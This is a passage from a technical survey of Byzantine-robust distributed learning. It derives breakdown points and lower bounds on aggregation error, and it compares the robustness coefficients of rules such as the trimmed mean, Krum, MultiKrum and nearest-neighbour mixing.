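If the first two workers are honest, their gradients are 2(θ − z) and 0. The average is θ − z, and both the variance and the squared average equal (θ − z)², so the variance bound holds with G = 0 and B = 1. The honest loss has its minimum at z. If the last two workers are honest, the same constants work and the minimum is at 0. Every output has an excess loss of at least z²/8 in at least one of the two scenarios, and z can be as large as the attacker likes. Two of the three workers are honest, but the data of one of them carry no information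 about θ, so there is only one informative honest worker and one Byzantine worker. The breakdown point for B = 1 is 1/3, which equals the fraction of Byzantine workers here.

The table gives the breakdown point for several values of B², using 100 workers as an example. The last column gives the factor that multiplies G²/μ in the lower limit, excluding the constant 1/8 or 1/2.

| B² | Breakdown point | Largest f below it, n = 100 | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) at f = 9 |
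|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 | 0.90 |

An f just below the breakdown point may therefore be permitted but of little use. With B² = 8, lowering f from 9 to 5 reduces the factor from 0.90 to 0.10. A breakdown point below one half also fits experiments by Allouah and colleagues, in which several robust rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

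### The condition number

Few people know B for their own problem, but if the local losses are convex, they can use the formula B² = 2Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1 from the background section. Here Lₘₐₓ/μ is a condition number, the largest curvature of any worker's loss divided by the smallest curvature of the average loss. The breakdown point is then 1/(1 + 2Lₘₐₓ/μ), which is 1/21, or about 4.8% of the workers, for a ratio of 10 and about 0.5% for a ratio of 100.

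The proof splits each worker's gradient ∇ℒᵢ(θ) into its value at the minimum θ* and its change from that value. The squared length of the sum is at most twice the sum of the two squared lengths. By convexity, smoothness and PL, the average squared change is at most (Lₘₐₓ/μ)‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². Doubling this bound and subtracting ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖², to convert the mean square to the variance, gives B² as the coefficient of ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖².

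This is sufficient, but the doubling often makes B² larger than necessary. In the five-worker example, every loss has curvature 1, so Lₘₐₓ/μ = 1 and the formula gives B² = 1, with a breakdown point of 1/3. But the gradients differ by the same amount at every θ, so B = 0 is enough and the breakdown point is 1/2.

A less wasteful split uses (x + y)² ≤ (1 + t)x² + (1 + 1/t)y², which holds for every t > 0. It gives

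B² = (1 + t)Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1 and G² = (1 + 1/t) · V

where V is the variance of the honest gradients at θ*. The published formula is the case t = 1. A smaller t lowers B² towards Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1 and raises the breakdown point towards 1/(1 + Lₘₐₓ/μ), at the price of a larger G unless V is zero. One problem can thus have many valid pairs (G, B), and the pair with the best breakdown point need not give the smallest ρ.

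For the class of all problems with a given Lₘₐₓ/μ, 1/(1 + Lₘₐₓ/μ) is a real barrier. Once f/n reaches it, f honest workers with curvature Lₘₐₓ can account for all the curvature μ of the honest loss while the other honest workers' losses are flat. The minimum then depends only on those f workers, and f Byzantine workers can imitate them but with a different minimum. For a condition number of 10, the barrier is 1/11, or about 9.1%, whereas the published formula gives 4.8%.

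By the theorem, once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the (G, B) class contains at least one problem on which every algorithm fails. If B comes from a loose formula, the class contains much harder problems than the one at hand. Above the threshold, a proof based on this B will then fail, but a smaller valid B may still give a guarantee.

### The non-convex version

When the guarantee bounds the squared gradient by ε instead of the excess loss by ρ, the condition on f/n stays the same, and the second condition becomes

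ε ≥ (1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The honest losses in the proof are strongly convex, so the PL conversion ρ = ε/(2μ) applies. The lower limit on ε is therefore 2μ times the limit on ρ, and μ cancels. With the symmetric attack, the factor 1/4 becomes 1. Quadratic losses are smooth, so expanding the class to include non-convex smooth losses cannot make the worst case easier.

The limit still applies when workers sample minibatches. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates the optimisation error, which vanishes with more samples, from a Byzantine error that remains.

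### Extra assumptions that lower the limit

A lower limit for a class of problems need not hold for a smaller class within it. For example, the lower limit on ρ is zero when G = 0. In this case every honest gradient vanishes at the minimum of the honest loss, which can happen when a model has enough parameters to fit all the honest data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then approach a zero gradient if B² is less than a constant times n/f.

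Another such assumption is that no honest gradient at the starting model is longer than some ζ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) use it in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, where the server shortens the longest gradients before aggregating them, so that the result is never longer than the longest honest gradient. They prove that the error is below the general limit when f/n is close enough to 1/(2 + B²), and report that the breakdown point rises to 1/2.

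The result is consistent with the earlier theorem, whose proof requires minima that are arbitrarily far apart at the breakdown point. A worker whose minimum is far from the starting model has a large gradient at that model, so a bound on the initial gradients excludes such cases. For PL losses, this bound also makes some finite guarantee trivial, because a server that ignores all messages and returns the starting model has an excess loss of at most ζ²/(2μ). A finite ρ is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the claim also limits the starting error, and it is more useful to compare ρ with the excess loss before training.

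The improvement below the general limit also holds only for a very narrow range of f. For B = 1, the constants in the theorem require f/n to be within 0.04% of the breakdown point of 1/3. Since f must be a whole number, this is impossible with fewer than about 2,560 workers.

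## Setting f and measuring how far a rule can be pulled from the honest average

The lower limits on ρ hold for every algorithm. How close an algorithm comes to them depends largely on its aggregation rule, which researchers can assess without training a model. They take n vectors, treat any f of them as possibly Byzantine, and compare the rule's output with the average of the rest. The coefficient κ measures the largest gap between the two, relative to how much the honest vectors differ from one another, and is later used to calculate ρ.

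### The (f, κ) inequality

An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · 1/(n − f) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summing over i in S

where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared distance between the output and that average, and the right side is κ times the variance of S. Allouah and colleagues introduced this definition in *Fixing by Mixing*, and it is still in common use. For example, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, apply it to training in which workers send only part of each gradient.

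The inequality must hold for any vectors, so it needs no assumption about how gradients are distributed. It therefore also covers attackers who choose their vectors after seeing the honest ones. It must hold for any S because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest. The bound includes the variance because the honest average is harder to locate when honest workers disagree.

In the earlier example with reports of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 and f = 1, the median is 2. If 100 is Byzantine, the squared error is 0.2 times the honest variance. If 0 is Byzantine, the squared error is about 600, but the honest variance is about 1,801, so the ratio is only 0.33. The other three choices of S give ratios between these two.

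When n − f vectors are identical, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly that vector. The plain average of four zeros and a 100 is 20 instead of 0, so no finite κ works for averaging.

### The lowest possible κ

Allouah and colleagues show in the same paper that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Their proof uses only n − f zeros and f ones as inputs.

Let S first be the n − f zeros. Their variance is zero, so the output must be 0. Now let S contain all f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its average is p = f/(n − f), its variance is p(1 − p), and the output of 0 has a squared error of p². Therefore

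κ ≥ p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) = f/(n − 2f)

With 20 workers and f = 2, κ is at least 2/16 = 0.125. If f = n/2, the zeros and the ones each form a set of n − f identical vectors. A finite κ would require the output to equal both 0 and 1, so no rule has one.

Four zeros and a one also gave the first lower limit on ρ, where the best output was a compromise between the two possible honest averages. (f, κ)-robustness rules out that compromise because it allows no error when the honest vectors agree. The symmetric attack gives the same bound without relying on this strictness, because every output is at least p away from one of the two honest averages, −p and p, and the variance is p(1 − p) in both cases.

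### The smallest valid constant

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust is also robust for every larger κ, so a published coefficient may reflect the proof as much as the rule. To get a single number for each rule, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define

κ* = sup of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / (variance of S)

over all vectors and all sets S of size n − f, leaving out cases where both numbers are zero. ("Sup" is the least upper bound.) A rule is (f, κ)-robust exactly when κ ≥ κ*. Any one choice of vectors gives a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound requires a proof that covers every choice.

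For the median of five numbers with f = 1, the two bounds meet at κ* = 1. The earlier argument for ρ = G²/2 showed that the median is never more than one standard deviation from the honest average, and it is exactly that far away when the honest values are 0, 0, 2 and 2 and the Byzantine report is 100. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, has the same κ* in any dimension, because the inequality holds in each coordinate and can be summed over all of them. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) quotes a general bound for this rule from Allouah and colleagues, 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))², which is 7.1 for n = 5 and f = 1.

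Allouah and colleagues called their analysis tight in a table that omits numerical constants. Bareilles and colleagues argue that several of these coefficients are loose, and they improve the bounds for Krum, a rule that returns the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. For n = 100 and f = 10, the earlier results placed Krum's κ* between 0.125 and 6.75, and the new ones place it between 1.2 and 6.6. Most of the change is in the lower bound, which rose almost tenfold. The older upper bound therefore had the right order of magnitude, and the disagreement is about constants.

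Those constants matter when choosing between two rules, because one may have a smaller published κ only because its proof was more careful. Bareilles and colleagues leave κ* open for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. For the coordinate-wise median with an odd number of workers, the argument for five numbers extends directly and gives κ* = (n − 1)/(n + 1 − 2f).

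### Total variance or the largest variance

The variance in the definition is a total over all d coordinates. In the *Trilemma* paper, Allouah and colleagues replace it with the variance in the single direction along which the honest vectors differ most:

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · max over unit vectors u of 1/(n − f) · Σ ⟨u, xᵢ − x̄⟩²

This maximum is the largest eigenvalue, or spectral norm, of the covariance matrix of the honest vectors. The total variance is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it is at least as large. A rule that satisfies the spectral version therefore satisfies the original version with the same κ. A rule that satisfies the original version also satisfies the spectral one, but κ may have to grow by a factor of d or n − f − 1, whichever is smaller, because n − f vectors can differ in at most n − f − 1 independent directions.

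Five workers are enough to show the full factor. Suppose the honest vectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the Byzantine worker sends (100, 100, 100). The honest average is zero, and the honest vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction and 3 in total. Each coordinate contains two 1s, two −1s and a 100, so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), with a squared error of 3. That error equals the total variance and is three times the largest variance in any direction, so the median's coefficient is 1 in the original version and 3 in the spectral version.

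The choice of version hardly matters when honest workers differ mainly along one direction, for instance because they fall into two groups with different data, but it does when the differences spread over many directions. This happens when each worker adds independent noise to every coordinate for privacy, since the total variance of the noise is proportional to d. Allouah and colleagues report that their upper bounds on the added error from combining privacy with robustness then have an extra factor of d for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, but not for their spectral rule. With few workers, switching versions changes κ by a factor smaller than d. For 18 honest workers, that factor is at most 17, even if the model has millions of parameters.

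### Earlier criteria

(α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the expected output to point within an angle α of the true gradient and limits the output's size. It treats honest gradients as independent samples around one true gradient, so it does not cover workers with different data. The proof that Krum meets it requires the sampling noise to be small compared with the gradient, which usually fails near a minimum because the gradient vanishes while the noise remains. Farhadkhani and colleagues objected in 2022 that even Gaussian noise violates this kind of assumption.

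Their own criterion, (f, λ)-resilient averaging, makes no assumption about the distribution of the vectors, and an input of n − f zeros and f ones shows that λ must be at least f/(n − f). Its weakness is that it measures the error against the largest distance between honest vectors, which one unusual honest worker can determine. Suppose n = 100, f = 10, and 89 of the 90 honest workers send 0 while the other sends 10. The variance of the honest values is about 1.1, but the largest distance is 10. Even the lowest possible λ, 1/9, then allows a squared error of 1.23, about nine times what the lowest possible κ would allow.

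Different rules are also optimal under the two criteria. Yi and colleagues study rules based on clustering with outliers. The version that finds the smallest ball around n − f of the vectors is optimal for λ, while the version that minimises the squared distances to a centre is optimal for κ.

Karimireddy and colleagues use (δ, c)-agnostic robust aggregation, which bounds the expected squared error by cδs². Here δ is the Byzantine share of the workers, c is a constant and s² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. "Agnostic" means the rule does not need s as an input. The bound applies to the expectation over the honest vectors and any random choices in the rule, so the squared error in a single round can be larger.

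*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an earlier form of this definition, which requires a rule to return the exact average when δ = 0. A rule can meet that requirement only if it knows δ. For example, given n − f zeros and f ones, a rule that tolerates f attackers must return 0, but if all the workers are honest, the exact average is f/n.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of (f, κ)-robustness without the squares. It bounds the output's distance from the honest average by κ times the average distance of the honest vectors from that average. This κ is not comparable to the usual one. With n − f zeros and f ones, the error is p = f/(n − f) and the average distance is 2p(1 − p), so the unsquared κ is at least (n − f)/(2(n − 2f)). With one attacker among a million workers, this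 lower bound is still more than 1/2, while the lower bound on the usual κ is close to zero.

### Setting f too high

Many rules require a guess, f̂, at the number of attackers. The trimmed mean, for example, drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The true number, f, may be different.

If f̂ is too high, the guarantee survives. Chen and colleagues prove that an (f̂, κ)-robust rule is also (f, κ)-robust for every f below f̂, by averaging the inequality over all subsets of n − f̂ honest workers. But such a rule cannot do as well as one designed for the true f. Given n − f̂ zeros and f̂ ones, it must return 0, in case all the ones are Byzantine. If all the ones are in fact honest, and the f Byzantine workers are among those that sent 0, the honest average is f̂/(n − f). The same calculation as before then gives

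κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂)

With 20 workers, two attackers and f̂ = 5, κ is at least 5/13 = 0.385. For f̂ = 2 the bound is 0.125.

| Setting f̂ (n = 20) | Lowest κ if f̂ attack | Lowest κ if 2 attack | Lowest κ if nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.200 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 1.167 | 0.636 | 0.538 |
| 9 | 4.500 | 1.000 | 0.818 |

This error arises because the rule must be able to ignore any f̂ workers, including honest ones with unusual data, and training does not average it out. In an example from Chen and colleagues, f̂ workers have a loss with one minimum, the rest have a loss with a different minimum, and the Byzantine workers follow the algorithm correctly. With any (f̂, κ)-robust rule and a constant learning rate, either the model's parameters never change or its excess loss cannot settle below f̂G²/(2μ(n − f − f̂)).

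They also construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times the lower bound. In the example with f̂ = 5, this upper limit is about 32. The result confirms how the best κ grows with f̂, but the constant is too large to be useful for calculating ρ.

The last column of the table sets f = 0, which gives f̂/(n − f̂). Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate, and derived tight lower bounds for gradient descent with such rules. The trimmed mean reaches f̂/(n − f̂) exactly, so no other rule with the same tolerance has a better worst case when all workers are honest.

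This worst case requires lopsided data. Trimming the same number of values from both ends leaves the average unchanged if the honest values in each coordinate lie symmetrically around their average, or if all the workers send the same vector.

### Setting f too low

Suppose the trimmed mean is set to f̂ = 2, but five of the 20 workers are Byzantine. The 15 honest workers all send 0 and the attackers all send 1,000. The rule drops two of the 1,000s and two of the zeros, and the average of the remaining 16 values is 187.5. The honest variance is zero, so no finite κ bounds this error, and the attackers can make it as large as they like by sending larger values. Chen and colleagues show that training with the trimmed mean can then diverge even if every honest worker has the same loss.

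The coordinate-wise median has no parameter to set, and its κ is finite whenever f is below n/2. But it always incurs the penalty that comes with the highest tolerance. With 20 workers and no attackers, its coefficient is 9/11, or 0.818, the same as the lower bound for f̂ = 9 in the table.

Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of mistake by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using 16 workers and the trimmed mean. Either all the workers were honest or four sent random noise. The table shows the percentage accuracy for the most and least uneven divisions of the data among workers.

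| Setting f̂ | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting f̂ to 3 instead of 4 lowered accuracy by 43 points with uneven data and 50 points with similar data. Setting it to 7 lowered accuracy by 11 and 2 points, respectively. So when f is uncertain, it is safer to set f̂ too high than too low, at least for this rule. But with uneven data and no attackers, accuracy with f̂ = 7 was a third lower than with the plain average.

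Random noise is a mild attack, so these results do not show the worst case for f̂ ≥ 4. With uneven data and f̂ = 4, the model did better with four attackers than with none, probably because the noise often produced the most extreme values, so the rule trimmed the attackers' values instead of those from honest workers.

### When the workers change from round to round

In many systems, only some workers take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a rule's protection then depends on the Byzantine share of the workers active in that round, not of all workers.

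Suppose ten of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 20 at random each round, so that two are Byzantine on average. With f̂ = 2, the number of attackers exceeds f̂ in about 32% of rounds. With f̂ = 5, it does so in about four rounds in a thousand. Raising f̂ to 7 cuts the chance of even one such round in a thousand to about 2%, but in a typical round with two attackers, κ is then at least 0.636, compared with 0.125 for f̂ = 2.

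If a round has more than f attackers, the (f, κ) inequality no longer limits the error in that round, and a proof of the (f, ρ) guarantee that applies the inequality in every round no longer holds. The round may not ruin the model, though, because the damage also depends on what the attackers send and how much the honest vectors differ.

The server cannot in general infer f from the vectors it receives. For example, if it receives n − f̂ zeros and f̂ ones, the ones could come from f̂ attackers, or every worker could be honest. Statistical assumptions about the honest data might help, but *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), which makes such assumptions, still lists adapting to an unknown Byzantine share as an open problem. For now, f has to come from other evidence, such as hardware failure rates or a limit on how many workers one party can register.

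## Choosing an aggregation rule: the known rules, their coefficients and their costs

No aggregation rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f), and the trimmed mean, one of the simplest rules, reaches this bound exactly. It is still not the best choice for every task, because κ* describes only the worst case and compares the error with the total variance over all coordinates. Other rules bound the error in each direction more tightly, use more of the data, or don't require knowing f.

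The numerical bounds below are for 17 workers, at most four of them Byzantine, so the floor is 4/9, or about 0.44. V is the variance of the n − f honest vectors, x̄ is their average, and d is the number of parameters.

### Trimming each coordinate or taking its median

To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the n values in each coordinate, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f. Given 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 with f = 1, it drops 0 and 100 and returns 2. Sorting all d coordinates takes on the order of dn log n operations.

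In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is (f, κ)-robust with

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

which is 3.9 for 17 workers. A direct argument gives a much smaller value. Fix the honest values in one coordinate. Raising a Byzantine value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the output is highest when all f Byzantine values exceed every honest one. The rule then drops those values and the f smallest honest ones, and returns the average of the n − 2f largest honest values. Let D be the distance of this output above the honest average. To balance it, the f dropped honest values must lie D(n − 2f)/f below the honest average, on average, so

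V ≥ [(n − 2f)D² + f · (D(n − 2f)/f)²]/(n − f) = D²(n − 2f)/f

So D² is at most V · f/(n − 2f). The same argument covers outputs below the honest average, and summing over the coordinates extends it to vectors. The trimmed mean therefore has κ* = f/(n − 2f), which answers one of the questions Bareilles and colleagues leave open. For 17 workers, κ* is 0.44, and the published bound is almost nine times too large.

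The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate, using about dn operations. The published bound on its coefficient, 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))², is 8.3 for n = 17 and f = 4. The exact formula from the previous section, (n − 1)/(n + 1 − 2f), gives 1.6. Unlike the trimmed mean's coefficient, the median's does not shrink to zero with f/n, because a single Byzantine report can decide the median whenever the honest workers are evenly split between two values.

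The median and the trimmed mean can both fail to make progress when each worker's data contain features that the others lack. For example, five honest workers might each send a gradient that is 1 in a different coordinate and 0 in the other four. The average is 0.2 in every coordinate, but the median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 both return the zero vector, so the model does not change. Yi and colleagues also object that the trimmed mean discards 2f values per coordinate, which is eight out of 17 workers' values when f = 4.

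### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n vectors. In the example with five different features, it equals the average by symmetry. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median, so its κ* for 17 workers is at least 1.6.

The published upper bound, again 8.3, has a short proof. Let D now be the distance from the geometric median to x̄. By the triangle inequality, each honest vector's distance to the geometric median is at least D minus its distance to x̄. For a Byzantine vector, it is at least the distance to x̄ minus D. The geometric median has a total distance no larger than that of x̄, and adding everything up gives

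(n − 2f)D ≤ 2 · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖, summing over honest i

The average honest distance is at most √V, so D² is at most 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² · V.

No general formula gives the geometric median, so servers approximate it. A common method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, repeatedly averages the vectors, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. The bound applies to the exact minimiser and may not hold if the algorithm stops early. Suppose four workers send 0, one sends 100, and the algorithm starts from the plain average, 20. One iteration gives 5.9 and two give 1.5, while the exact answer is 0. If the fifth worker sends 1,000 instead, each of these estimates is ten times larger, so no fixed number of iterations from that starting point has a finite κ. Yi and colleagues use a single iteration for the geometric median in their experiments, so their results for it do not test the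 exact minimiser.

### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself as one of them, and returns the vector with the lowest score. The 2017 version used one fewer neighbour. With reports of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 and f = 1, the scores are 14, 6, 6, 14 and 28,814, so Krum returns 1 or 2. Computing all the distances takes on the order of dn² operations.

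For 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, Bareilles and colleagues place Krum's κ* between 1.6 and 8.4. *Fixing by Mixing* had given an upper bound of 8.7. The lower bound of 1.6 comes from an example in which eight workers report 1 and nine report 0. Krum returns 0, but if four of the zeros come from Byzantine workers, the honest average is 8/13.

Krum returns a single worker's vector, so it loses the benefit of averaging. The squared distance from an honest vector to x̄ is V on average. When honest vectors differ by independent noise in many coordinates, nearly all of these squared distances are close to V, so Krum's squared error is roughly V even when nobody attacks.

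MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the m vectors with the lowest ones. With m = 4, it returns 1.5 in the five-report example, the exact honest average if 100 is the Byzantine report. The 2017 Krum paper suggested this extension, and many practitioners prefer it, but Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that it is robust:

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{(√2 + 1)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²}

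This inequality is reversed in their main theorem but correct in the two theorems from which that theorem follows. When f/n is small, the bound equals Krum's until m reaches about 0.17n and then falls. It is lowest at m = n − f, where it is 5.3 for 17 workers.

Even at m = n − f, the bound tends to 1 as f/n shrinks, so it does not establish that MultiKrum's coefficient is of order f/n. A small change to the proof does. Bareilles and colleagues treat the deviations from x̄ of the honest vectors that MultiKrum keeps as if they could all add up. But the deviations of all n − f honest vectors sum to zero, so those of the kept vectors sum to minus those of the omitted ones, and at m = n − f there are at most f omitted ones. With the rest of the proof unchanged, the bound becomes

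κ* ≤ f/(n − f) · (1 + (√(2(n − f)) + √f)/√(n − 2f))²

This is 3.5 for 17 workers and approaches 5.8f/n when f/n is small.

However, MultiKrum cannot reach the floor. Bareilles and colleagues consider f reports of −1, n − 2f reports of 0, and f reports just below 1. The reports of −1 are slightly farther from the rest, so MultiKrum with m = n − f leaves them out (if n > 3f) and returns almost f/(n − f). If those reports were honest and the ones near 1 were Byzantine, the honest average would be −f/(n − f). The error would then be twice the minimum implied by the floor, so κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f), or 1.8 for 17 workers. The trimmed mean drops both ends and returns 0, halfway between the two possible honest averages. We call this input the tilted attack because it is the earlier symmetric attack with one side moved slightly inwards.

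Rules that score vectors by distance can also miss a large error in one coordinate when there are many parameters. Suppose honest values have a variance of 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, independently, so the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 20,000. Four Byzantine workers send the honest average with 99 added to one coordinate. Their squared distance to an honest vector is about 10,000 + 99², or 19,800, and their distance to each other is zero, so they get the lowest scores. MultiKrum with m = 13 averages them with nine honest vectors, and the output is off by about 30 standard deviations in the attacked coordinate. This error is well within the (f, κ) bound, because its square is only about 930 and the total variance is 10,000.

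### Searching for the tightest group

Some rules look for the most compact group of n − f vectors and return its average. They differ in how they measure compactness.

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) chooses the group whose two farthest members are closest together. Yi and colleagues note that it was the first rule to match, up to a constant factor, the best possible λ, the coefficient that compares the error with the largest honest distance. Its κ* is less favourable. The chosen group differs from the honest one by at most f members and has a diameter no larger, so the error is at most 2f/(n − f) times the honest diameter. The squared honest diameter can be as large as 2(n − f)V, which gives a κ of 8f²/(n − f), or 9.8 for 17 workers.

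This dependence on f² is real, because one honest worker with unusual data can make a group that includes Byzantine workers the most compact one. Suppose one honest worker sends −1, f − 1 send 0, and n − 2f send a tiny positive number, while the Byzantine workers all send a value just below 1. The group with the smallest diameter then consists of the tiny positive values and all f Byzantine values. For f ≥ 2, this implies κ* ≥ (f + 1)²/(n − f − 1). This lower bound is only 2.1 for 17 workers, but for 1,000 workers and f = 100 it is 11.3, about 90 times the floor.

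MDA also requires a lot of computation, because the server has to compare every way of leaving out f vectors. There are 2,380 ways with 17 workers and f = 4, and trillions with 100 workers and f = 10.

Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) instead chooses the group whose variance is smallest in its worst direction. Allouah and colleagues introduce it in the *Trilemma* paper and prove that

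κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

is enough, which gives 2.6 for 17 workers. The result holds for the stricter, spectral version of the definition, and therefore also for the total variance. On the tilted attack, SMEA chooses the same group as MultiKrum, so its κ* is at least 1.8.

Allouah and colleagues give SMEA's running time as the number of possible groups times d³, since they compute the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix for each group. The server can avoid the d³ factor by computing the same eigenvalue from an (n − f) × (n − f) matrix of inner products, which it needs to compute only once. But it must still find an eigenvalue for every group, so SMEA suits only small systems.

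*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) avoids this search with the covariance-bound agnostic filter (CAF), which *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes as a computationally efficient variant of SMEA. The server first gives every vector a weight of 1. In each pass, it computes the weighted average and the direction in which the weighted vectors vary most, then lowers each vector's weight according to its contribution to the variance in that direction. If the vectors are the single numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, for example, 100 accounts for 80% of the variance in the first pass. The server stops when the weights sum to less than n − 2f and returns the weighted average from the pass where the variance in that pass's direction was smallest. CAF needs f but no bound on how much honest vectors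 vary.

### The clustering rules of 2023

Yi and colleagues treat aggregation as a clustering problem with outliers, where the goal is to find a centre whose n − f nearest vectors lie as close to it as possible. Finding the best centre anywhere in space is NP-hard, so their two rules try only the n vectors themselves as centres, which at most doubles the quantity that each rule minimises. Each rule then returns the average of the n − f vectors nearest to the chosen centre. Computing the distances takes on the order of dn² operations.

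MeanwO ("1-mean with outliers") minimises the sum of squared distances to the centre. That sum is Krum's score, so MeanwO chooses the same vector as Krum but returns the average of that vector's neighbourhood instead of the vector itself. Yi and colleagues prove a κ of 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², the same formula as the published one for the trimmed mean. It gives 3.9 for 17 workers, and the tilted attack again gives a lower bound of 1.8.

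CenterwO ("1-center with outliers") minimises the largest distance to the centre instead. Like MDA, it is near-optimal for λ but sensitive to a few unusual honest workers. Yi and colleagues state in a remark that its κ matches the floor up to a constant factor, but their proof gives a formula of order f²/n, which equals 21.8 for 17 workers.

The remark is correct for MeanwO but false for CenterwO. Suppose two honest workers send −1 and the other honest workers send 0, while the Byzantine workers send values just below 1, one of them slightly closer to 0 than the others. CenterwO chooses that value as its centre and averages all f Byzantine values with n − 2f zeros. For f of at least 2, κ* is therefore at least (f + 2)²/(2(n − f − 2)). With 1,000 workers and f = 100, this lower bound is 5.8, compared with a floor of 0.125.

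### Nearest-neighbour mixing before a rule

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) replaces every vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself. The server then applies an ordinary rule to the n mixed vectors. Suppose the honest workers send 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the Byzantine worker sends 2. The median of the five reports is 2, while the honest average is 1. NNM turns each 0 into 1 and each 2 into 1.5, so the median of the mixed values is 1.5, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25.

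In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule F is (f, κ)-robust, NNM followed by F is (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

The proof begins with one honest vector xᵢ and its mixed version yᵢ. Both yᵢ and x̄ are averages of n − f vectors, and they have all but at most f of these in common. Because yᵢ uses the vectors nearest to xᵢ, the ones it uses in place of honest vectors cannot be very far away. This gives

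‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (average of ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² over honest j)

The average squared distance between two honest vectors is 2V, so averaging over all honest i bounds the mean of ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² by 8f/(n − f) · V. That mean is the variance of the mixed honest vectors plus the squared distance between their average and x̄. F adds a squared error of at most κ times this variance. Combining F's error with the distance between the average and x̄ gives a total squared error of at most κ + 1 times the bound.

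If κ stays bounded as f/n shrinks, κ′ is of order f/n, the best possible order. For Krum with one Byzantine worker among 1,000, the bound falls from 6.0 to 0.056, although the lowest possible value is 0.001. But the constant 8 cancels the benefit at many realistic values of f, because κ′ can be below κ only if 8f/(n − f) is less than 1, which requires f/n to be below 1/9 whatever the rule.

For Krum's older bound, 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), write φ for f/n. The lemma then gives a lower coefficient only if

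70φ² − 68φ + 6 > 0

For φ below one half, this means φ < 0.098. With 100 workers, NNM lowers the bound from 6.66 to 6.06 at f = 9 but raises it from 6.75 to 6.89 at f = 10. With 17 workers and f = 4, NNM raises the bound from 8.7 to 23.8. For the coordinate-wise median with an odd number of workers, substituting the exact κ* into the lemma gives κ′ ≤ 16f/(n + 1 − 2f), which improves on κ* only when f < (n − 1)/16.

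A better proof could reduce the constant only by a limited amount. In the tilted attack, NNM replaces every report at 0 or near 1 with the same average, almost f/(n − f). This produces n − f identical vectors, and any rule with a finite κ must return their common value. NNM followed by any such rule therefore has a κ* of at least 4f/(n − 2f), which is four times the floor. Adding NNM to the trimmed mean makes the worst case at least four times as bad.

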